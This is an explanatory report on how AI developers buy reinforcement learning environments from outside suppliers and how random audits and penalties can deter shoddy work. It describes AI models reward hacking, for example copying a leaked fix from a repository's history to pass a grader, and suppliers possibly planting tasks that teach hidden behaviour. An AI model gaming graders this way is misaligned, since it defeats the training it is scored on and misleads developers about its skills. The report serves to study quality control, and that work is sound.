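# Audit-backed contracts and penalties for outside suppliers of reinforcement learning environments

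## What AI developers buy from environment suppliers, and what can be wrong with it

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts an assignment many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to do more of what scored well. The large AI developers rely heavily on RL, which requires a steady supply of assignments and of simulated workplaces in which to attempt them. Developers make some of these themselves and buy many from outside firms. A delivery can contain thousands of items, and an expert needs significant time to check even one properly, so a buyer can examine only a few closely.

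An audit-backed contract is one way to address that problem. The buyer draws a random sample from the delivery and has experts examine it. If they find defects, the supplier may have to give a refund, wait longer for payment, forfeit a bond or lose the next order. How well this works depends on what is being sold, who sells it and what kinds of defects it has.

### A bug, its tests and the score

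An RL environment is the simulated setting in which a model acts during training. For example, a supplier might take a software project as it stood just before its programmers fixed a bug, and package it with an operating system and tools for reading files, editing them and running code. The supplier then adds an instruction to fix the bug and a grader, which is the program or model that scores an attempt. In this example, the grader runs the project's tests and reports whether they pass. The instruction and grader together make a task. A rollout is the record of one attempt by a model at a task, from the first command to the last edit.

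Other environments are copies of websites or office software, with tasks such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city or building a pivot table from raw sales data. Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain gathered answers for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, from 18 people at environment start-ups, leading labs and smaller new labs. They found that the trade had no settled vocabulary, and some people used "environment" for both a single package and the whole collection. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often carries just one, so a contract that counts faults per environment will mean very different things for the two products.

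In a common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25, so a passing attempt is 0.75 above average and a failing one is 0.25 below. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of these numbers but not their sign.) The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the steps in passing attempts more likely and the steps in failing attempts less likely. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This is why several of the people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128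 attempts.

That arithmetic is the same however an attempt earned its score. Reward hacking is getting a high score from the grader without doing what the task was meant to require. In the repository example, a careless supplier may leave the project's later history in the package, and the model can then look up the real fix and copy it. Suppose four of the 64 attempts do this and none of the others succeeds. The pass rate is about 6%, so the task looks hard and useful on a dashboard, but each update makes the model slightly more likely to look for leaked answers.

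Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of an environment's quality, even though models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year. Developers also reuse successful rollouts as worked examples in other stages of training, so a rollout in which the model copied the answer may be used as an example of good work.

### Who sells, and who buys

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) counted more than 35 young companies selling environments at the start of 2026. Almost all were at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Some have since raised large sums. In July, Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms with their codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads, announced that it had raised $40 million (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).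 Its backers include individuals who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all likely customers.

The second group consists of large data firms, such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake, that used to sell mainly human-labelled data and moved into environments. Their advantage is that they can put many doctors, lawyers or programmers on a project faster than a developer could hire them. Mercor draws on a network of more than five million experts, who write the tasks and the graders. In July 2026 it bought Deeptune, a start-up that had copied hundreds of business applications and had raised $43 million that March (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor had been one of Deeptune's customers. By November Mercor had raised another $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, partly to build more environments, and its annualized revenue had passed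 $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*).

Even a firm of that size depends on very few buyers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) summarises a Mercor financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news outlet. According to the document, Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a push to sell the same services to ordinary companies, which would reduce that dependence. For now the developers hold a good deal of power, and they have used it. When Meta took over much of Scale AI, once among the largest data contractors, several other developers mostly stopped buying from Scale because they did not want Meta to see what data they were requesting.

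AI developers buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment firms, is often a new firm's first customer, and makes most of its suppliers build to a set technical framework so that it can manage so many at once. They describe OpenAI as buying from a smaller pool while building its own human data team, and Google DeepMind as leaving purchases to separate research teams. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Developers who build their own environments save the supplier's margin, keep their training priorities secret, and can watch the work being done, which no outside buyer can.

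In China, distrust of the environments on sale has pushed developers to build their own. Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs for Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* in May 2026, heard that the local data industry was of fairly poor quality and that it was often better to build environments in-house. Chinese developers also buy abroad. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, though nobody has separated out the share spent on environments. Mercor plans an office in Asia next year to win more of this business, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

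### Prices

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed on a range of about $200 to $2,000 per task. An especially complex software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Contracts often come to six or seven figures a quarter. One founder spoke of seven figures or more, and a researcher at one of the newer labs had seen $300,000 to $500,000. Two founders independently said that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as deals that let the supplier sell the same tasks to others. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful replica of a product as complicated as Slack costs around $300,000, by one account.

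The newer figures, which cover whole environments and yearly budgets, are less certain. Lambert had heard of Anthropic or OpenAI paying more than $10 million for single environments and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in total. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion over the following year. Wing VC, an investor in Bespoke Labs, estimates in *RL Environments for Agentic AI* that Anthropic's actual spending was tens of millions of dollars a year under contracts signed in 2025, growing three to five times into 2026. That growth could bring the total into the hundreds of millions, so Lambert's figure and Wing VC's may both be about right. It is unclear whether Anthropic has spent the $1 billion it was reported to be discussing.

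In a hypothetical contract, a developer orders 2,000 tasks at $1,000 each, for a total of $2 million. The supplier can save $400 on each task by taking a shortcut, which means knowingly doing work below the agreed standard to cut costs. The developer audits 40 tasks (2%) chosen at random, and an inspector has a 70% chance of recognising a shortcut in a task they examine. The price is within the reported range, and the other figures are illustrative.

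### What a bad task costs the buyer

The purchase price is often the smaller part of the loss, because the developer also spends computing power on every task it trains on. The usual estimate of this computing cost comes from Mechanize, a start-up that sells software engineering tasks. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) assume that one attempt at a task uses 500,000 tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of Grok 4's output at the time, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

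Computing for the 2,000 tasks in the invented contract costs $4.8 million, on top of the $2 million purchase price. A buyer who discovers after all five runs that a task is worthless has lost $3,400 on it, of which a full refund of the purchase price returns $1,000.

There are reasons to doubt the $2,400 estimate. Mechanize benefits if developers believe that buying cheap tasks wastes money. The estimate also relies on a forecast of how long each attempt would be. In August 2025 the company was seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt, which lowers the lifetime figure to $480. And the public price of a model's output measures what the developer could have earned by selling the computing power, which is more than the cost of running the chips. The amount wasted also depends on what is wrong with the task. An impossible task fails every time, so a developer who monitors pass rates can drop it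 after the first group or two. A task with a leaked answer produces a plausible mix of passes and failures, so it stays in the pool, uses its full share of computing, and teaches the model the wrong thing.

Still, developers have good reason to pay for quality. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even a billion dollars a year on environments is small by comparison, so saving a little on tasks is a poor bargain if it makes training runs worse.

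### Why quality is hard to see on delivery

A buyer can detect some faults immediately by running an automated check on every task in a delivery. Kourabi and Patel describe one such check, used to build SWE-rebench, a public collection of programming tasks. It accepts a task only if at least one test fails before the known fix, every such test passes after it, and the tests that passed before still pass. Together with earlier filters, this check cuts about 450,000 candidate code changes to 21,336 tasks, under 5%.

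The check establishes that the right answer passes. It leaves open whether wrong answers pass too, and that is the question on which reward hacking turns. To settle it, somebody has to let a capable model loose on the task many times, read the rollouts that scored well, close the hole and start again. One founder said that this takes "many many iterations". Difficulty raises a similar puzzle, since a task that no model solves may be excellent or may be impossible. The dependable test is to have a second expert solve it without seeing the answer, and that roughly means paying for the expert's work twice. Nor can buyers lean on outside scrutiny. Most suppliers keep their environments closed and sell them under exclusive contracts, so the one customer is often the only party in a position to notice a fault. (Researchers have measured how common faults are in public task collections, and the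 rates are not reassuring.)

Economists call this hidden action, because the buyer sees the product but not the effort that went into it. Suppose a delivery contains two tasks, each priced at $1,000. One task's writer spent an afternoon trying to cheat the grader and fixed the flaws that turned up, while the other's writer did no such testing. Both tasks install and pass the automatic check. If nothing else distinguishes them, the market rewards skipping the testing, since both tasks sell for the same price and the untested one took less work.

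Hidden action also explains why quality control, rather than a shortage of talent, limits the trade. "Maintaining quality while scaling is the number one bottleneck that people see," one founder told Barber and Denain, adding that experts are not especially hard to find but are hard to manage. Another founder said that the difficulty of making more tasks at the required standard held back revenue. Suppliers have the same problem with the contractors who write, check or grade their tasks as buyers have with suppliers. A researcher at one of the newer labs asked how anyone makes sure that contractors are "not just using LLMs", the language models that can draft a passable task in minutes. Suppliers also use such models openly to generate data and judge attempts. According to Lawfare, Mercor's chief executive has confirmed that the company spends more on tokens than on its employees.

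Buyers can also hide information from suppliers, who often do not know whether a customer uses their tasks for reinforcement learning or for something else. A supplier told that its tasks "did not work in training" has little means of checking, which will matter once payment depends on whether they worked.

### Careless, malicious and opportunist suppliers

A defect is a fault in a delivered task that breaches the contract, whether or not anyone intended it. Firms with different motives can deliver the same defect, and a penalty affects each firm differently.

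A careless supplier intends to deliver good work but fails to. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that website copies thrown together with AI coding tools were too buggy to be useful, a failure that need not involve fraud. A fifteen-person start-up that has just won its first big contract may not know how many of its graders leak. Penalties help here only to the extent that they lead the firm to spend more on checking, and only if it knows how to check.

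A malicious supplier, or a malicious person inside an honest one, might deliberately plant tasks that teach a model some hidden behaviour, and would accept a lost fee as a cost of the operation. None of the complaints that Barber and Denain collected concerns sabotage, but that is little reassurance, because competent sabotage would not lead to complaints.

The opportunist knows what good work requires and leaves some of it out when that is profitable. On the invented contract, taking a shortcut on every task saves $800,000. Suppose the supplier earns a gross margin of 33%, the figure Mercor reported for the second quarter of 2026 (for its whole business, not environments alone). Honest work on the contract then earns $660,000 before overheads, and taking shortcuts throughout raises that to $1.46 million. The buyer's experts will examine only 40 of the 2,000 tasks.

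## How a small chance of being caught and a large penalty deter a supplier

Forty inspections can deter a supplier from taking shortcuts on 2,000 tasks if getting caught costs it far more than the shortcuts save. This reasoning comes from the economics of crime. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different gains and losses. Becker had burglary, tax evasion and traffic offences in mind. A firm deciding whether to test a grader properly is a simpler case, since both its gain and its punishment are sums of money.

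The rule that a fine should equal the harm done divided by the probability of having to pay it dates to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, according to *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005). Becker later treated that probability as something to choose along with the fine, because catching people costs money. A buyer of RL tasks likewise chooses how much to inspect and how much to charge the supplier when an inspector finds a problem.

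### The sum for a single task

Suppose the supplier takes a shortcut on one task of the invented contract. It saves $400 for certain. The random draw picks that task with probability 2%, and the inspector then recognises the shortcut with probability 70%, so the chance of getting caught is 0.02 × 0.7, or 1.4%. The expected penalty is 1.4% of whatever the contract charges for a caught shortcut. For a supplier that cares only about average gains and losses (economists call it risk-neutral), the shortcut stops paying when

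penalty per caught shortcut ≥ saving / (audit rate × catch rate).

A contract that only refunds the price of a bad task is far too weak to deter the shortcut. With a 1.4% chance of being caught, the expected refund on a $1,000 task is $14, while the shortcut saves $400. A supplier that took the shortcut on all 2,000 tasks would expect 28 findings, refund $28,000 and keep the rest of the $800,000 it saved. To make the shortcut unprofitable, the penalty has to reach $400 / 0.014, or about $28,600 per caught task, nearly 29 times the price.

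This assumes that the supplier keeps the $400 even when the inspector catches it, which is realistic because the saving consists of wages it never paid. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on checking firms that customers pay to fine-tune a model, assumes instead that the cheat gains only if nobody notices. Its condition for deterrence is that the penalty divided by the gain must exceed (1 − P)/P, where P is the chance of detection. For the invented contract, this assumption lowers the required penalty by exactly $400, which hardly matters. The difference matters more when detection is likely. If an auditor samples 10 of 200 items and 10 of the 200 are bad, the penalty need only be 1.45 times the gain under *ReplayAudit*'s assumption, but 2.45 times if the cheat keeps the gain when caught.

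The buyer can lower the $28,600 penalty by inspecting more tasks or by inspecting them better. Inspecting 10% of the tasks lowers it to about $5,700. The buyer would have to inspect 57% of the delivery, or 1,143 tasks, for a refund alone to deter the supplier. Raising the catch rate from 70% to 95% lowers the penalty to about $21,000, while a catch rate of 30% raises it to about $67,000.

Only the product of the penalty and the probability of being caught matters to a risk-neutral offender, so halving inspections and doubling the penalty deters just as well and saves inspectors' time. Becker concluded that the cheapest policy is a very high fine with a probability of being caught close to zero. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a fine cannot exceed what the offender owns, and many scholars have offered other reasons why real fines should stay below the maximum.

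The formula above divides the supplier's saving by the chance of being caught, while Bentham's rule uses the harm to the buyer instead. By the higher estimate of computing costs, a worthless task that survives five training runs costs the buyer $3,400, which gives a penalty of $3,400 / 0.014, or about $243,000. The $28,600 penalty is enough to deter an opportunist because it already removes the gain from cheating, but it gives a careless supplier too little reason to check its work. Under that penalty, each defective task it delivers costs it $400 on average, so it will spend up to $400 on preventing one. The $243,000 penalty raises that limit to $3,400, which is what prevention is worth to the buyer.

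### The chance of finding something in a batch

Most of the time the supplier's decision is about a whole delivery. If it takes shortcuts in a given share of the tasks, each inspected task produces a finding with probability share × catch rate. The chance that an inspected task produces nothing is 1 minus that, and the chance that n inspected tasks all produce nothing is the same number multiplied by itself n times. So

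chance of at least one finding = 1 − (1 − share × catch rate)^n.

*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) uses the same expression for the probability that a criminal who commits n offences is convicted at least once.

With shortcuts in 10% of the tasks, each inspection has a 7% chance of a finding, and 0.93 multiplied by itself 40 times is 0.055. The buyer finds at least one shortcut with probability 94.5%. With only five bad tasks in the 2,000, the figure falls to 6.8%. (The formula treats the draws as independent, whereas a real auditor would not inspect the same task twice. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, give the exact expression for drawing without replacement. Here it changes the 94.5% by about a tenth of a percentage point.)

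The chance of detecting bad tasks depends much more on the number of tasks inspected than on the fraction inspected. If a tenth of the tasks in a delivery of 20,000 were bad, forty inspections would also have about a 94.5% chance of finding at least one, although the audit rate would be only 0.2%. But the supplier's total saving would be ten times larger, so the penalty would have to increase with it.

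Rare faults are harder to catch. A supplier that hid five bad tasks in every batch of 2,000 would have to deliver ten batches before the chance of a finding passed 50%, and 43 before it reached 95%. Lim and Yong face the same problem in checking whether a company ran the AI model it promised to run. They split one computation by a large model into 163 pieces, always check the first and last, and check three of the other 161 at random. A single false piece among the 161 therefore has a 1.9% chance of being checked. It would take 37 independent audits of the same fault to have an even chance of catching it, and 160 to have a 95% chance. An opportunist has little reason to exploit this gap, because five shortcuts save only $2,000, but five bad tasks might be enough for someone whose reward comes from outside the contract.

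### Why a fixed penalty leads to all or nothing

The simplest clause to write is a fixed penalty on the batch: if the inspectors find any shortcut, the supplier owes a stated sum. The supplier's expected gain is then

$800,000 × share − penalty × [1 − (1 − 0.7 × share)^40].

The table gives the results for two penalties, with money rounded to the nearest $1,000.

| Tasks with shortcuts | Saving | Chance of a finding | Expected gain, $500,000 penalty | Expected gain, $900,000 penalty |
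|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2,000 | 6.8% | −$32,000 | −$59,000 |
| 20 | $8,000 | 24.5% | −$114,000 | −$212,000 |
| 200 | $80,000 | 94.5% | −$393,000 | −$771,000 |
| 1,000 | $400,000 | almost 100% | −$100,000 | −$500,000 |
| 2,000 | $800,000 | almost 100% | +$300,000 | −$100,000 |

With a $500,000 penalty, a supplier loses money on average by taking shortcuts on a few tasks but profits by taking them on every task. The chance of a finding climbs steeply with the first shortcuts and then flattens out as it approaches 100%, while the saving keeps growing at the same rate. A supplier that has already taken shortcuts on 200 tasks can save another $720,000 by taking them on the other 1,800. Doing so raises the chance of a finding by 5.5 percentage points, which adds about $27,000 to the expected penalty.

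The supplier's expected gain is a convex function of the share, which means its graph sags in the middle and its highest point is always at one end. The opportunist therefore compares taking no shortcuts with taking them on everything. Since taking them on everything means almost certain discovery, the penalty must exceed the whole $800,000 to deter it. A penalty between $28,600 and $800,000 would deter a single shortcut but not 2,000 of them.

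If the contract instead charges a penalty for each caught task, the amount the supplier can expect to pay grows in proportion to the number of shortcuts, so every additional shortcut adds to it. If all 2,000 tasks contain shortcuts, the inspectors can expect to catch 28, and 28 penalties of $28,600 come to about $800,000, the same total as before.

The two designs also have very different consequences for honest mistakes. A well-meaning supplier that delivers 20 defective tasks, 1% of the batch, pays $8,000 on average if the penalty is charged by the task. Under a fixed penalty of $800,000, it faces a 24.5% chance of a finding and pays about $196,000 on average, which is about 30% of the $660,000 gross margin it would earn on the contract. A fixed penalty high enough to stop an opportunist therefore also gives a well-meaning but imperfect firm good reason to turn down the work.

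### Worse offences must cost more

A flat penalty lacks what Stigler calls marginal deterrence, the extra discouragement attached to doing something worse. In the best-known example, a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might "just as well take $5,000". Raising all penalties to the maximum, as Becker's cost-saving argument suggests, removes marginal deterrence. Stigler proposes making the expected penalty rise with the expected gain, so that a larger offence never leaves the offender better off than a smaller one.

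Offences under a task contract differ in kind as well as number. Suppose that skipping a proofread of the instruction saves $50 and that inspectors are as likely to notice it as the $400 shortcut. A penalty of about $3,600 is enough to deter it. If the penalty is instead $28,600 for either or both, a supplier that has already skipped the proofread has no reason to avoid the worse shortcut on the same task, since it will pay the same sum if an inspector opens the file.

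Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion through what they call general enforcement. A police officer beside a road will notice litterers as well as speeding drivers, so one patrol sets the chance of detection for both. An expert who opens an RL task can likewise see a leaked answer, a broken test and a confusing sentence. If the buyer inspects often enough to deter the worst faults, lower penalties are enough to deter the minor ones, and only the gravest need the maximum. A low maximum limits how finely a contract can grade its penalties, however, because setting the penalties for the worst faults well above the rest may leave those for minor faults so low that suppliers commit them freely.

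Stigler noticed that a criminal does better with a few very large thefts than with many small ones, because each further offence adds to the risk of capture. A supplier has the same opportunity when a delivery mixes ordinary tasks with $20,000 engineering tasks. If every task has a 2% chance of inspection, a shortcut that saves $8,000 on an expensive task is as risky as one that saves $400 on a cheap task, and deterring the $8,000 shortcut would take a penalty of about $571,000. Stigler observes that the state pursues more serious offenders more tenaciously. A buyer can similarly inspect expensive tasks at a higher rate, or inspect all of them.

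### Mistaken findings and nervous suppliers

The analysis so far assumes that inspectors miss some shortcuts but never condemn a sound task. Polinsky and Shavell show that both kinds of mistake weaken deterrence. A supplier compares the expected penalty for cheating with the expected penalty for honest work, and missed shortcuts lower the first while wrongful findings raise the second. The smaller the difference between the chance of paying when guilty and the chance of paying when innocent, the larger the penalty must be to deter cheating.

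If the inspectors in the invented contract also failed 5% of the sound tasks they examined, the difference would shrink from 70 percentage points to 65, and the penalty per caught task would rise to about $30,800. An honest supplier would receive two wrongful findings per batch on average and lose about $61,500. The fixed penalty would work far worse, because with 40 inspections and a 5% error rate, even a perfect batch has an 87% chance of at least one finding. Since an honest supplier would pay nearly as often as a cheat, the penalty on this $2 million contract would have to exceed $6.2 million to make honesty the better choice.

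Extra audits of the same quality do not fix this. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proves this for a proposed market in which owners of idle graphics cards run AI models for strangers and might secretly run a smaller model than the customer paid for. The paper uses Becker's condition for deterrence, that the audit rate times the detection rate times the money at stake must at least equal the gain from cheating. Doubling the audits allows the operator to halve the money at stake, but an honest worker then faces twice as many wrongful findings at half the cost each, and loses the same amount. Whether a scheme can both deter cheats and keep honest workers depends on the ratio of the inspectors' false-alarm rate to their detection rate. In the paper's example, inspectors detect 90% of cheating and honest workers will tolerate losing 1% of their income, so a false-alarm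 rate above 0.9% makes the scheme unworkable at any audit rate. The invented contract allows a slightly higher rate because the shortcut saves only 40% of the price. If a supplier is prepared to lose $10 per task to wrongful findings, the inspectors can condemn no more than about 1.7% of the sound tasks they see. The buyer therefore gains more from a second opinion on each suspected defect than from a larger sample.

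A risk-averse supplier would rather give up $400 for certain than accept a 1.4% chance of losing $28,600, so a somewhat smaller penalty will deter it. But exposing risk-averse people to large fines also makes them worse off, and Polinsky and Shavell (1979) showed in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that this can justify smaller fines and more frequent checks. In their model, the state bears some of the loss by collecting less in fines, and it makes up the difference in taxes. In a supply contract, an honest firm could still be unlucky or wrongly accused, so it would presumably ask for a higher price if the penalty were large. If suppliers are risk-averse enough, the buyer does better with more inspections and smaller penalties.

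Risk aversion also helps least where the buyer needs it most. A firm that takes one shortcut is gambling, because it will probably escape and might lose a great deal. A firm that takes 2,000 is hardly gambling at all. Under the penalty per task it can expect somewhere between 22 and 34 findings, so its bill is fairly predictable, and under the fixed penalty it knows almost exactly what it will owe. Some firms may even like the gamble. Judges and other people with court experience tend to believe that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, and Becker showed that in this model the belief holds only for offenders who enjoy risk. A start-up with few assets can behave like one of them, since it cannot lose more than it has. (How real people and firms respond to audits and fines is an empirical matter, and researchers have run field experiments on it.)

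### Auditing when there is nothing to find

Suppose the penalty is high enough that every supplier works honestly. The buyer's experts keep inspecting 40 tasks from each batch and find no shortcuts. Before long, someone in the buyer's finance department will question whether the inspections are needed. If the buyer then stops them and suppliers find out, suppliers can profit from shortcuts again.

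Game theorists call this an inspection game. Assume that inspecting a task costs the buyer $1,000, so that an audit costs $40,000, and that the fixed penalty is $1 million. Assume also that a batch made entirely of shortcuts is worth nothing to the buyer. If the buyer always audited, the supplier would never cheat and the buyer would waste $40,000 each time, but if the buyer never audited, the supplier would always cheat. Without a binding promise on either side, the only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The buyer audits 80% of batches, so that the expected penalty for cheating equals the $800,000 it saves the supplier. The supplier cheats on 4% of batches, so that the expected penalty income from an audit equals the cost of the audit. Between bad batches and audits, the buyer loses an average of $80,000 per batch.

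If the buyer commits in advance to auditing 80% of batches, or slightly more, the supplier no longer gains anything by cheating, so it works honestly, and the buyer's cost falls to the price of the audits, about $32,000 per batch. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) proves a general version of this result for an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over many periods. An inspector who can commit to a probability of inspecting, for example by using a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify, inspects exactly as often as one who cannot, but the other side now obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, it breaks the rules at every opportunity. A buyer with a yearly audit budget should therefore never let suppliers learn that the budget is spent.

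*Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking whether employees have looked at patient records without good reason, likewise finds that a published and binding audit strategy leaves the hospital better off than any outcome without one. It adds that harsh punishment also hurts the punisher, since a hospital that threatens its staff with high fines may get less work out of them. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) treats it as natural for the inspector to commit first, because the inspector can announce its plans openly and someone planning a violation cannot.

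If a buyer can't commit in advance to auditing, the contract has to give it a reason to audit. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, derived the best contract for that case and found that the buyer audits more often than it would if it could commit. The buyer therefore spends more on inspection, and some cheating still occurs.

*Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games* (Leshem and Tabbach, 2012) considers an enforcer who can see how serious a violation is before deciding how hard to investigate, as with an oil spill, and who can undo part of the damage by catching the culprit. If the sanction is low, that enforcer does better to decide case by case than to commit in advance, because a promise to investigate does little to deter violations. A buyer whose contract allows only refunds is in much the same position. Under random audits, its supplier risks losing only $14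 per shortcut, so the buyer may get more from sending its inspectors wherever pass rates look strange.

If a buyer has many suppliers and one team of inspectors to follow up every suspicious finding, each supplier will receive less attention when they all cheat at once. Widespread cheating could therefore sustain itself, as could widespread honesty. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) studies games with one auditor and several different agents, and designs the audit strategy to protect the auditor's result even in the worst stable outcome. A developer with a dozen suppliers would be wise to make its inspection team large enough for the case in which many of them cheat at once.

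A buyer can make its promise to audit credible by taking the decision away from anyone tempted to save money by skipping audits. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, analysed income tax audits and found that a government that could not fully commit to an audit policy could do as well as one that could, if it delegated the policy to a manager with a simple incentive scheme based on public totals. An AI developer might delegate auditing to a separate quality team, or to an outside firm whose fee depends on completing the agreed number of inspections.

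The other device is a public lottery. In Lin and Zhang's design, a random number decides which results to audit. Nobody can know the number until the worker's result is on record, and anyone can repeat the calculation, so the operator cannot skip audits without being noticed or single out a worker it dislikes. The same method would work for a batch of 2,000 tasks. Buyer and supplier agree beforehand on a public source of random numbers and a date, and on that date both can work out which 40 tasks to audit.

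The supplier has to hand over its final files before the draw selects which tasks to audit. Lim and Yong measured what happens when the party under audit can see the draw before its work is final. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a cheat could fabricate part of the computation, check which pieces the draw had selected, and start again until the draw missed the fabricated part. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. A supplier of tasks would work more slowly, but it could still repair the 40 selected tasks and leave the other 1,960 alone. Before the draw, the buyer should also record a digital fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. After the draw, the supplier must not be able to withdraw the batch and submit another in the hope of a more favorable draw.

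## What field experiments show about audits, auditors and fines

Deterrence theory assumes that a supplier knows its chance of getting caught, believes the buyer will collect the penalty, and weighs both against what it saves by cheating. Economists have tested whether people and firms behave this way by changing the odds of an audit, or how auditors are paid, for randomly chosen groups of village road builders in Java, taxpayers in Denmark, mayors in Brazil and textile plants in India. The road builders and mayors were in a similar position to an environment supplier, since they received money for work that nobody could fully check.

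### A certain audit of village roads

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with gravel, typically with a government grant of about $8,800. A village team bought the materials and hired the workers. It could steal by billing for rock that never arrived, or for labour that villagers had given free. Once a gravel road is finished, it is hard to see how much sand and rock lies under the surface. The government's audit agency normally visited about 4% of such projects. After the grants were final but before construction began, 283 villages, chosen at random by subdistrict, learned that the agency would certainly audit them.

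To measure the theft, engineers dug ten holes in each road and worked out how much material it contained, while surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Four short test roads, built under supervision, showed how much material normally disappears without theft. Olken then compared the estimated cost of each road with the village's accounts. The share of road spending that was missing was 27.7% in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit and 19.2% in villages where an audit was certain.

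That is a fall of about 30%. The estimate for the roads alone is somewhat uncertain, because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and one alternative calculation reduces the fall from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8. The fall is about nine points in all of Olken's calculations when they include the walls and culverts beside the roads. The prospect of an audit seems to have been enough to cause the fall, because villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than those still waiting for their first visit.

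Almost all the cheating was in quantities. The prices in the accounts were close to market prices, presumably because anyone can look up the price of a load of gravel. A supplier of RL tasks is likewise safest taking shortcuts that the automatic check misses, such as not testing whether the grader can be cheated.

Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared when an audit was certain, apparently because auditors could rarely prove theft and village officials were rarely prosecuted. The auditors reported some problem in 90% of the villages, but mostly in the paperwork. Half the villages had kept their expenditure ledgers incorrectly, and 38% had broken the rules on tendering. Villages with worse paperwork did have more money missing, so the auditors were checking the right things. Officials mainly had to fear having the findings read out at a public meeting and perhaps having to return the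 money in front of their neighbours. In an earlier version of the paper, Olken found that audits had the largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years. In those villages, estimated missing spending was only about 6% when an audit was certain.

The invented contract has the same weakness, because the buyer may recognise a shortcut but be unable to prove it to a supplier that disputes the charge. If the buyer could prove only one in five of the shortcuts its inspectors recognised (another illustrative figure), the chance that a given shortcut costs the supplier anything would fall from 1.4% to 0.28%, and the penalty needed to deter it would rise from $28,600 to about $143,000.

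The audits may also have moved some of the corruption elsewhere. The auditors did not check who got the jobs, and in villages that expected an audit, relatives of the project's head became 14 percentage points more likely to work on the road. Overall, 30% of households had a member working on it for pay. Olken leans towards seeing the hiring as a substitute for theft, but allows that officials under scrutiny may simply have wanted workers they trusted. A supplier that learns that inspectors concentrate on graders could likewise spend less on the instructions.

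Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suspects that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might have achieved most of the benefit for much less, and cites a study of call-centre workers in which extra monitoring brought diminishing returns. Inspecting more tasks also brings diminishing returns. If a tenth of the tasks contain shortcuts, going from 40 inspections to 80 doubles the cost of the audit but raises the chance of finding at least one shortcut only from 94.5% to 99.7%.

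### Audits by lottery in Brazil

Brazil offers a closer counterpart to a low random audit rate kept up for years. In 2003 the federal comptroller's office began picking municipalities by public lottery and auditing their use of federal money. It sends 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to examine a random selection of projects. A municipality's average chance of being picked in any one lottery was 1.3%, close to the 1.4% chance that the buyer in the invented contract catches a given shortcut. But there were usually several lotteries a year, so the chance of at least one audit during a mayor's term ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state.

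By February 2015 the office had carried out 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, some of which were audited more than once. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, used these repeats to compare municipalities facing their first audit with others that had been audited before. The two groups were otherwise alike because the lottery chose which municipalities were audited. Corruption was 8% lower in those with an earlier audit, which also made legal action 20% more likely.

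The 8% is the effect of having already been audited, not the effect of a 1.3% audit rate. Both groups faced the same chance of a future audit, so any deterrent effect the lottery had on both cancels out in the comparison. In the simplest version of the theory, a past audit should have almost no effect, because a mayor who knows the odds learns nothing about them from being selected once.

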